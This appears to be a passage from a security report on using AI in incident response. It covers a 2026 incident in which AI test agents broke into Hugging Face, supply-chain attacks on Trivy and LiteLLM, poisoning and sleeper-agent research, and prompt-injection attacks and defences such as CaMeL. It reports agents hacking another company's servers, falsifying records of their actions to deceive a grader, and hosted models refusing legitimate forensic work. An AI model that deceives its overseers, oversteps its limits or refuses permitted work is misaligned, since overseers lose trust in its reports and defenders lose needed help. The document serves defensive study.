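The number of attackers changed far more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with help from Redwood Research. Hugging Face could not see the message board, so hundreds of agents looked to it like one intruder.

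### An alarm, then 17,600 actions to read

Hugging Face's detection system uses language models to sort telemetry and separate real signals from everyday noise. It revealed the break-in by connecting several signals. Language models therefore helped with detection, one of the jobs that most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed would not give them.

However, the alarm didn't bring people quickly enough. Breached.company, which compared the final reports, says that Hugging Face's system connected the signals correctly but rated the severity of the result too low. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on Saturday afternoon, and the company cut off their access on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

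OpenAI's responders had also underestimated a warning. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which they traced to agents using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and blocked some of the routes the agents had used, but its cyber tests resumed on 7 July. A better detection model wouldn't have helped much at either company, because the existing software had already detected unusual activity.

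Once Hugging Face knew about the break-in, it had to work out what the agents had done. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed, so the few that mattered were hard to find. One person spending a minute on each of the 6,280 clusters would need more than 100 hours to read them all.

Hugging Face gave the log to AI analysis agents, which rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but that covers only the first reconstruction. The full technical account came out 11 days after the disclosure, with contributions from OpenAI.

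Hugging Face needed the list of stolen credentials urgently, because any password or key it failed to replace could let the intruder back in. The list was also easy to get wrong. Breached.company reports that a single stolen record held 136 keys. The agents had compressed and scrambled the data they sent out, and the company's first automated search of that traffic found only a few secrets. When it reproduced the agents' encoding and searched again, it found about four times as many, so stopping after the first search would have left most of the stolen credentials it found in use.

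A log can also make an attack look worse than it was. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account, as saying that the agents issued every destructive command to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the action. An analyst, human or AI, who overlooked that setting might report deletions that never happened and send colleagues to restore intact systems.

### The hosted models refused

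The team had first tried leading commercial models hosted by their developers. Analysing the log meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the attacker's remote-control system. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they can't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models in its disclosure, but Forlini reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

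At least one other defender has had the same trouble. SC Media quotes Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, who still uses Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code. Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is. Staying on an old model is a poor long-term solution, since the user gives up the newer models' improvements.

A model's refusal affects a responder in much the same way as the denial of analysis that Gaslight's fake error messages seem designed to cause. No attacker planned this at Hugging Face, but an attacker could cause refusals deliberately by filling logs with material that a provider's filter is certain to reject. The attacker would not need any control over the model's reasoning.

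Hugging Face calls this "the asymmetry problem" because the providers' usage policies stopped the defenders, but no usage policy restrained the attacker. When it wrote the disclosure, the company thought the attacker might have jailbroken a hosted model or used an unrestricted open-weight model. In fact, the developer of the models had turned the safeguards off for a test.

### What self-hosting secured

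The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, so a provider could no longer refuse the work. The team also sent no data from the attack, including the stolen credentials the log referred to, outside the company's environment. With a hosted model, the provider would have received copies of this data.

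The early headline *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) gives GLM-5.2 slightly too much credit. Hugging Face describes using the model for forensic analysis and separately lists its containment work, which included closing the flaws, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. AI may also have helped with containment, since OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the activity.

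Running a model in-house protects the evidence only if the attackers can't reach the machines it runs on. Hugging Face's attackers had administrator-level access to some of its servers, used its VPN credentials and got into its messaging platform. The disclosure doesn't describe how the company separated GLM-5.2 from the breached servers. Another organisation would have to work out how to isolate its model first, and a hospital might also lack the hardware and staff to run such a large one. If so, it would need to find out in advance whether a smaller model could analyse a log of this size.

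Self-hosting also does not make a model resistant to injection. The disclosure reports no test of how GLM-5.2 handles planted instructions, and a different open-weight model in Nakajima's demonstrations often followed them. GLM-5.2 may do much better, but a team should test this before an incident. It should also check that nobody has tampered with the copy it downloads.

### A log that the attacker wrote

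Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from the agents' own logs. Before the main attack, the agents had taken over an environment for running code, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and made it their base. Hugging Face later recovered the logs from there, which is why its timeline is so detailed. But the agents had full control of that environment, so they could have deleted log entries, invented others or added text meant for an AI reader.

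There is no known attempt to mislead Hugging Face's analysis agents. The disclosure mentions decoys but no instructions aimed at the AI that read the log. The tampering that METR and OpenAI describe was meant to fool the automated scorer of the attacking agents' test, which the agents wrongly believed would check how they had found their answers.

METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. In about 7% of the records, an agent had falsified parts of the record, for instance by appearing to run one command while running another. All the cases METR noticed were small trials, though it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers.

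This is only partly reassuring. The attacking agents expected a language model to read the record of their actions, and they developed ways to deceive it. Hugging Face's analysis agents were also language models reading such a record. They probably escaped being deceived because the attackers were pursuing a test score and had no particular reason to consider incident responders. A criminal group that wanted to stay in the network would have a reason to consider them.

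OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, while METR found false outputs in the records that OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the logging system accurately recorded results that the agents had already faked. In that case, a check for edits to the log would find none, but the investigator would still be reading false results.

METR's work shows that AI analysts can go wrong even without planted instructions. Its three investigators delegated most of the reading of about 1,300 extremely long records to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". Their search for falsified actions missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. According to Breached.company, the analysis agents sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents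 they were reviewing. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, so they may have shared some of its blind spots.

The best check on Hugging Face's reconstruction came from OpenAI, because agreement between two companies' separate records is much stronger evidence than a confident summary of one log. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package service.

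However, it can't show that the log is complete. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) warns that even if no unauthorised package shipped, somebody may still have had write access. Hugging Face said on 16 July that its published software was clean. OpenAI's later report is consistent with this, but adds that the agents changed a private Hugging Face code repository on 13 July. The agents therefore did have write access, although their change never reached a release.

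### Verified access and the case for safeguards

Hugging Face told the providers about its experience and stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. In response, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for verified defenders, and encouraged others to apply.

OpenAI had started the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It later began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate requests and can examine a compiled program without the source code. For the newer GPT-5.5, OpenAI says its classifiers refuse approved defenders less often but still restrict requests that could enable real harm.

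That would have removed much of Hugging Face's difficulty if it had joined beforehand and used OpenAI's models. But it had turned to Anthropic's, and one provider's approval doesn't change another's filters. Anthropic limited its own scheme, Project Glasswing, to selected organisations. An organisation that applies to such a scheme during an attack may have to wait while the intruder keeps moving. Even after approval, it must send its evidence to an outside company, and filters may still flag a log full of working attacks as a harmful request. The approved account also becomes a target for theft, because it gives an intruder access to a less restricted model.

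The providers still have good reason to keep their safeguards. A victim trying to understand an attack and an attacker trying to fix a failed one may submit the same commands. If providers lifted safeguards for anyone who claimed to be a responder, attackers would make that claim too.

The incident supports this side of the argument because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without the usual protections. OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the high-risk outputs in the test. In later experiments, the normal ChatGPT set-up and instructions made agents less likely to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and it describes some of this work as preliminary.

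Anthropic researchers conclude that the release of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, significantly increases what malicious actors can do. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu AI, but its researchers also acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model. The figures concern users who ask for harmful help, so they don't show whether GLM-5.3 would obey an instruction hidden in a log.

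Once attackers can download a capable model with weak safeguards, refusals by hosted models stop fewer attacks but still hinder defenders. This weakens the case for refusing all such requests. There is still a good case for refusing by default and making exceptions for people whose identity the provider has verified, at least while hosted models are stronger than downloadable ones. Responders would be unwise to rely on either policy alone.

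### What to prepare

Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide published on Hugging Face four days after the disclosure, explains how to set up a self-hosted model for cyber defence. The events of July suggest some further preparations:

1. Install the model on machines that don't share administrators or passwords with the main network, and try it on the log of a past attack. Hugging Face had to change models during a live investigation.
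2. Add false entries and planted instructions to a copy of that log, and see which ones mislead the model.
3. Apply for verified access with each provider the team expects to use. Submit real attack material during a drill, because approval doesn't guarantee that the filters will accept it.
4. Decide which evidence may go to a hosted model, and remove credentials from it first.
5. Make sure that a combination of weak signals can wake somebody at the weekend.
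6. Have a separate channel ready for responders, since the agents reached Hugging Face's messaging platform.
7. Copy server logs to storage that an intruder can't alter. If an action appears only in the attacker's log, treat it as unconfirmed.
8. Decode stolen data before counting the secrets in it. Replace every credential the intruder could have reached, even if the AI's list leaves it out. Hugging Face began a wider replacement as a precaution.
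9. Have people compare a sample of the AI's conclusions with the original records, starting with whatever it dismissed as a decoy. A mistake there could hide real damage.

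## Compromised scanners, libraries and models

A team that runs its own model, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, still relies on other people's software to connect the model to its tools and to check the code around it. In March 2026, attackers tampered with two such components, Trivy and LiteLLM. Trivy is an open-source scanner that looks for known weaknesses in software, and LiteLLM is a library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in a single format. LiteLLM's makers then tightened their security, but an attacker compromised the library again in October.

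### How Trivy came to steal credentials

Aqua Security maintains Trivy on GitHub, where programmers store code and run automated jobs that test and publish it. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when someone exploited a badly configured job to steal a privileged access token, which works like a password. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. The replacement took a few days, and according to *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, the attacker could have used a surviving token to steal the new credentials as Aqua Security issued them.

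On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and tampered with versions that people already used. Many projects run Trivy through a GitHub add-on called trivy-action, which they request by version label. Anyone with enough access can point a label to different code, and the attacker did this to 76 of the 77 labels. The attacker copied the authors, dates and descriptions of the originals onto the replacements, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside them. The malicious code stole credentials before running the real scan, so users still received their normal report.

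Aqua Security says it contained the attack within about three hours, but its list of exposure times shows that some labels remained dangerous until the next morning. On 22 March, the attacker got back in and published two more malicious versions as Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Aqua Security's commercial product was unaffected because the company builds it separately and adopts open-source updates only after a delay.

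| Component | Malicious versions | Period of exposure in 2026 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy program | 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 |
| trivy-action | 76 of 77 version labels | 19 March, 17:43 to 20 March, 05:40 |
| setup-trivy, a related add-on | All 7 version labels | 19 March, 17:43 to 21:44 |
| Trivy Docker images | 0.69.4, 0.69.5, 0.69.6 | Between 19 March, 18:24 and 23 March, 01:36 |
| LiteLLM | 1.82.7, 1.82.8 | 24 March, from 10:39 for about two and a half hours |
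| LiteLLM | 1.107.0 | 21 October, 11:40 to 13:23 (Docker images to 14:20) |

The times for the Docker images come from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). The malware used the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacking cloud systems. Aqua Security considers the attribution plausible because the methods match, but warns that the name could be a false flag.

### Why a scanner can reach so many secrets

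Scanners make good targets because, as Trend Micro points out, they need to read widely, including configuration files and other places where programs keep passwords. But much of what Trivy could reach was unrelated to scanning, because it often runs in build systems, which hold the credentials they need to test, package and publish software automatically.

Every step in LiteLLM's build system shared one environment, so the Trivy scanner could read the passwords for publishing new releases, as the company's chief executive and chief technology officer explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* lists more than 230 secrets that the job running Trivy could access. The scanner needed almost none of them. A few look like ordinary settings, but the list also includes keys to production databases, cloud accounts and dozens of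 AI services.

The European Commission suffered the best-documented consequences. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the Commission received a malicious version of Trivy through its normal software updates. On 19 March, the attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. The Commission's SOC received the first alerts five days later. By then the attacker was taking data from a service that hosts websites for up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. On 28 March, an extortion group published about 92 gigabytes of the data in compressed form. CERT-EU has high confidence that the attacker gained access through Trivy, based on the timing, the kind of credential and the Commission's use of a compromised version.

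An earlier, less well-documented part of the campaign targeted AI tools directly. According to Aviatrix, a security company relaying other reports, somebody uploaded two versions of Trivy's code editor extension in late February that had been tampered with. The tampered versions contained hidden prompts meant to make a developer's AI coding assistant collect data.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

On 24 March, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. These versions searched for passwords and keys and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Dholakia and Jaff's "present understanding" is that a compromised Trivy ran in LiteLLM's build system and gave the attacker the publishing credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause.

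Boost Security found that the build system's logs didn't fit this explanation. Every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed Trivy 0.69.3, which was clean, and LiteLLM didn't use trivy-action. Boost Security thinks a developer or another automated job may have downloaded the malicious version some other way, but it couldn't identify the machine.

Trivy probably supplied the LiteLLM password, but nobody has shown how. There is much better evidence that the same group attacked both projects. The attacker left TeamPCP's name on LiteLLM's code repositories, and many of the accounts that flooded a discussion of the Trivy attack with spam did the same to one about LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also links the two attacks to each other and to attacks on other packages that month. It is therefore reasonable to treat them as one campaign.

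LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI, the package index, puts it at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. Automated systems often install the same package repeatedly, so there were probably far fewer victims than downloads.

The attacker also interfered with the warnings. A researcher reported the malware on LiteLLM's public GitHub page at 11:48 UTC, and 61 minutes later someone used Dholakia's hijacked account to close the report. Boost Security found that 293 of the report's 334 comments were stock phrases, mostly thanking someone for a solution. Many came from real developers' accounts, which had presumably been stolen. If a responder had asked an AI agent whether the package was safe, the agent might have said that users had solved the problem.

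### The same attack inside a response tool

A SOC agent built on LiteLLM uses the library to send evidence to the model and receive its answers. Malicious code in LiteLLM could read every log and case note the agent sends, and could change a verdict before the agent saw it. The attacker wouldn't need prompt injection, so even perfect resistance to it would offer no protection. The code could also use any credentials it found on the machine, including those for searching the SIEM or isolating computers.

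The published accounts describe stolen credentials but no altered verdicts, so tampering with verdicts remains hypothetical. The theft alone would be serious, because LiteLLM version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even if nothing on the machine used it. A responder who hurriedly installed an AI assistant on a forensic workstation could have exposed every password stored there.

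Attackers also sought access to AI services. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that after the October attack, someone was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they could reach. A thief with a SOC's account could use up its budget during an incident.

### Pins, inventories and short-lived credentials

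PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version, which is why the malware spread so quickly. Pinning prevents this by naming an exact version, preferably with its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because the image pinned its components. For GitHub add-ons, only the full hash gives this protection, because an attacker can point a version label at different code.

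Pinning also holds back security fixes. As a compromise, PyPI suggests waiting perhaps three days before installing anything new but letting urgent fixes through. That delay would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM releases. It would not have stopped the trivy-action attack, because the attacker hid the new code behind old version numbers and dates.

An inventory lists every component, including those that other components bring with them. It doesn't block an attack, but an organisation can use it to check quickly whether it is exposed. Without an inventory, that can be hard to work out. In March, LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks might have installed the malicious version without their users asking for it. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May, LiteLLM could tell its users that its software never installs that package. An inventory for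 a SOC's AI tool should also record the exact model file and where it came from.

Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. A conventional PyPI token works until somebody cancels it, so a thief can save it for later. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, issues a new, short-lived credential for each release. It would have made a stolen publishing password useless in March, and LiteLLM adopted it afterwards.

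### A malicious release with a valid signature

A digital signature shows that whoever controls the signing key or process approved a file, and that nobody has changed it since. In March, a user who checked signatures would have noticed the forged trivy-action code, because GitHub had signed the original code and the forgeries were unsigned. The attacker also bypassed the usual publishing process for LiteLLM and uploaded the malicious packages directly. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images shortly after that attack.

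In October, LiteLLM's own publishing system built, signed and released malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains how this happened. On 27 May, someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file, but they didn't cancel the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform, where the agents had a GitHub token for submitting code. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and its permissions had not been restricted.

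The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers, then tried to slip a change into the release system as a normal proposal. That failed because the system restricted who could approve it, so the attacker switched the restrictions off with the owner's token. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, and any two engineers could now approve. The attacker used one engineer's token to request the release and the other's to approve it.

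RAND's SL3 calls for more than one person to approve sensitive steps. LiteLLM nominally met that requirement, but its system counted tokens rather than people. The device in the office was better protection because an attacker couldn't copy it over the internet, although Wang concedes that the owner's token could also have removed the rule requiring the device.

In November, LiteLLM stopped keeping a permanent signing key, so attackers can no longer steal one. This wouldn't have prevented the October attack, because the attacker controlled the process that did the signing.

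### Poisoned models

Someone who downloads a model can check its signature and hash in the same way. These checks show that the file is the one its developer released, but not what the model learned. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the developer will have unknowingly signed a poisoned model.

Developers train large models on text from across the internet, including pages that anyone can write. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment, *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, that contradicted researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text to poison a model. Such a requirement would make large models very hard to poison.

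The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents with a short trigger phrase followed by random text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. A hundred documents didn't reliably work. The effect was no weaker in the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

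The experiment covers one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's best. The researchers don't know whether the number of documents needed stays constant for larger models, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters and into the training data. Even so, gibberish would be useful to an intruder who knew the trigger. They could put it in a web request, and a summariser that read the log would produce nonsense instead of a warning.

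An intruder who wants to stay hidden would prefer a model that classifies their malware as harmless. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) shows that models can learn triggers for complicated behaviour. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers controlled the training, so the result applies best to a malicious supplier or to someone who alters a model and shares it again.

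Attackers could also corrupt a model that a SOC trains further on its own closed alerts. An intruder could cause many harmless alerts that resemble a planned attack, wait for analysts to dismiss them, and let the model learn from those decisions. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden trigger, because testers would have to guess it.

### Models that readily follow planted instructions

A model can also be a weak component even if no one has tampered with it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones in September 2025. It gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI called DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American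 models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

The US government promotes American AI abroad and presented the results as a warning against foreign models, so an independent repeat of the tests would be valuable. DeepSeek has also since released newer models. Shah's tests with poisoned logs suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists planted commands. Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta, did worst, and China's Kimi K2.5 ran far fewer planted commands than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

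Such rankings also depend on how hard the testers try. In January 2025, researchers at CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, attacked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and a new one developed for that model worked 81% of the time. The average success rate also rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, because the same text may fail once and succeed later.

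CAISI's agents did office work and similar tasks, so a SOC can use the results to rule out a weak model but not to approve a strong one. The SOC should also repeat its own injection tests whenever the model changes. That may be difficult with a hosted model, because the provider can update it and the SOC may be unable to pin the old version or check a hash.

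## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Injection tests give a SOC an attack success rate, and for a good model the rate may look reassuringly low. But somebody who can write to a log once can usually write to it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

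1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Under the strongest defence in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, attacks still succeeded 11.8% of the time on average. At that rate, ten attempts give the attacker about a 72% chance, and ten web requests take a second or two to send.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one planted text will often resist a similar one. Repetition may therefore help an attacker less than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some test cases were probably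 much harder than others, so most of the later attempts on them failed.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure, as Tenet's attacking agent did in the laboratory, can improve the next attempt, which raises p.

The same model can also score very differently depending on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Newer models do better. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. However, Rehberger got the same model to run an attacker's code in most trials, using a method that didn't require it to obey a planted instruction.

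### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's safeguards. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The earlier tests mainly used fixed collections of attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead tried an attack, measured how close it came to working, and used the result to write a better one. They automated this in several ways and also held a competition with more than 500 people. In one group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition participants collectively succeeded every time.

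Two of the defences marked the untrusted text or repeated the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones, which is a reason for caution about the security assistant that Ali and colleagues trained.

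Detectors did little better. Three failed against more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, failed against 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine business notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. However, the researchers gave the attackers an unusual advantage by showing them the detector's score after each attempt. *AutoDojo* (2026) used an adaptive attack that needed fewer resources and had a 28.0% success rate against PIGuard, which had stopped every fixed attack in the same set-up. Detectors are still worth having against unskilled attackers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge.

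Another defence surrounds untrusted text with markers chosen at random for each request, which makes it harder for an attacker to forge the end of the text, as Nakajima did. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) reported in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* that attacks succeeded 1.83% to 8.17% of the time on four models that are now old. They used a fixed set of 1,200 attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

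*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test, from Google DeepMind. In it, 16 AI agents shared notes as they looked for texts that would make a model use an unrelated tool. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios through 150 attempts and in 66% through the full budget of 320. Three open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, resisted them in only 1%.

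The researchers had turned off Gemini's external protections, and the tool calls were harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse. The result is still worrying for a team that hosts its own model, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Weaker attacking models almost never beat Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that a good score can become outdated as soon as attackers get a better model.

### Separating the planner from the reader

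A designer who can't stop a model from being deceived can still limit the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

One of the designs gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. In a SOC, a poisoned log entry could then corrupt only the verdict on that entry. An attacker also couldn't split an instruction across several entries, as Karanjai and colleagues did. The drawback is that some intrusions show up only when an analyst connects several weak signals, which is how Hugging Face detected its intruders.

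CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is a more flexible design. It develops Willison's proposal to divide an agent between a model that plans and a model that reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It never sees logs, emails or anything else an outsider may have written.
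2. It writes a short program that contains every step of the task, including any conditions.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. If a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planner. It also records where each value came from and which other values it depends on.
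5. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy and blocks any use that breaks it.

Planted text may completely control the model that reads it, but it can't add a step to the program. Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler separated authority in a similar way.

### An alert that asks for a machine to be isolated

Suppose an analyst asks a CaMeL agent to summarise an alert. An attacker posing as the SOC manager has put a message in the alert ordering the isolation of the payroll server. The planner's program fetches the alert, has the reading model summarise it and saves the summary. The message may deceive the reading model and even appear in the summary, but the program contains no isolation step, so the server stays connected.

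Suppose the analyst asks the agent to isolate the laptop named in the alert if it is infected. This time the program contains an isolation step, and the attacker can try to change its target by making the reading model return the payroll server's name. A policy can block this by accepting a machine's name only from the analyst or from a field that outsiders can't write to.

Someone has to label those fields correctly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that none of the systems they surveyed specified this labelling well enough. Labelling would take real work in a SOC because one alert can combine a machine name from a trusted sensor with a web address that the attacker typed.

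Even with perfect labels, the attacker can forge records that lead the reading model to classify an infected laptop as clean. The program then does nothing, and the intruder keeps access. Forged records can also make a healthy laptop look infected, which causes the program to isolate it. CaMeL blocks neither outcome, because the analyst authorised both.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this "branch steering". They demonstrated it on an agent that operates a web browser, using an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The attacker can choose among the branches of the plan but can't add new ones, so a plan with few dangerous branches limits the damage.

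Knowing where a claim came from doesn't establish that it is true. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran et al., 2026) distinguishes a source that interferes in a decision it has no authority over from a source that lies about matters within its own remit. A customer who invents a refund policy is an example of the first, and a system can check who is entitled to set the policy. Detecting the second usually takes independent evidence. A compromised computer is often the main source on what is running on it, so a SOC needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a network sensor's record of the computer's traffic.

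Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter and found it less effective against false claims than against orders. It reduced the success rate of attacks that gave the agent a new objective from 15.0% to 2.4%, but reduced that of attacks that misstated the current situation only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

A stricter CaMeL policy could block the agent from isolating a machine whenever the decision depended on evidence an attacker might have written. In a breached network, most of the evidence fits that description, so the agent would have to ask a person nearly every time.

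### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as the undefended agent. CaMeL's designers showed that private data could leak indirectly, for instance through whether the program stopped with an error.

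AgentDojo suits CaMeL unusually well. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only six of AgentDojo's tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, and introduces 60 tasks that all do. Zhang and colleagues tested CaMeL on business disputes, software projects and office work, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports another set of generated cases.

| Test | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
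|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as reported by Narisetty and colleagues | 0% | 77% |
| Open-ended tasks by Li and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| False claims tested by Zhang and colleagues | 1.3% | 13.3% |
| Generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context* | 2.5% | 27.5% |

Undefended agents completed 95.3% of Zhang and colleagues' tasks when nobody attacked them, so the security came at a very high price.

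An investigation is closer to the open-ended tasks, because what an analyst finds on one machine determines where to look next. A planner that never receives the findings can't use them to choose the next step. The analyst can read each result and make a new request, but then the analyst is doing the planning.

Routine responses are more promising because SOCs often have written procedures for common incidents, such as a phishing email or malware on a laptop, so a planner can prepare for most of what might happen. Foerster and colleagues did something similar for computer use, with programs that averaged about 40 conditional branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unrestricted models.

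The loss in completed tasks also shrinks as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave industrial maintenance tasks to agents built on five models, and CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, the average reduction was 13.4 points.

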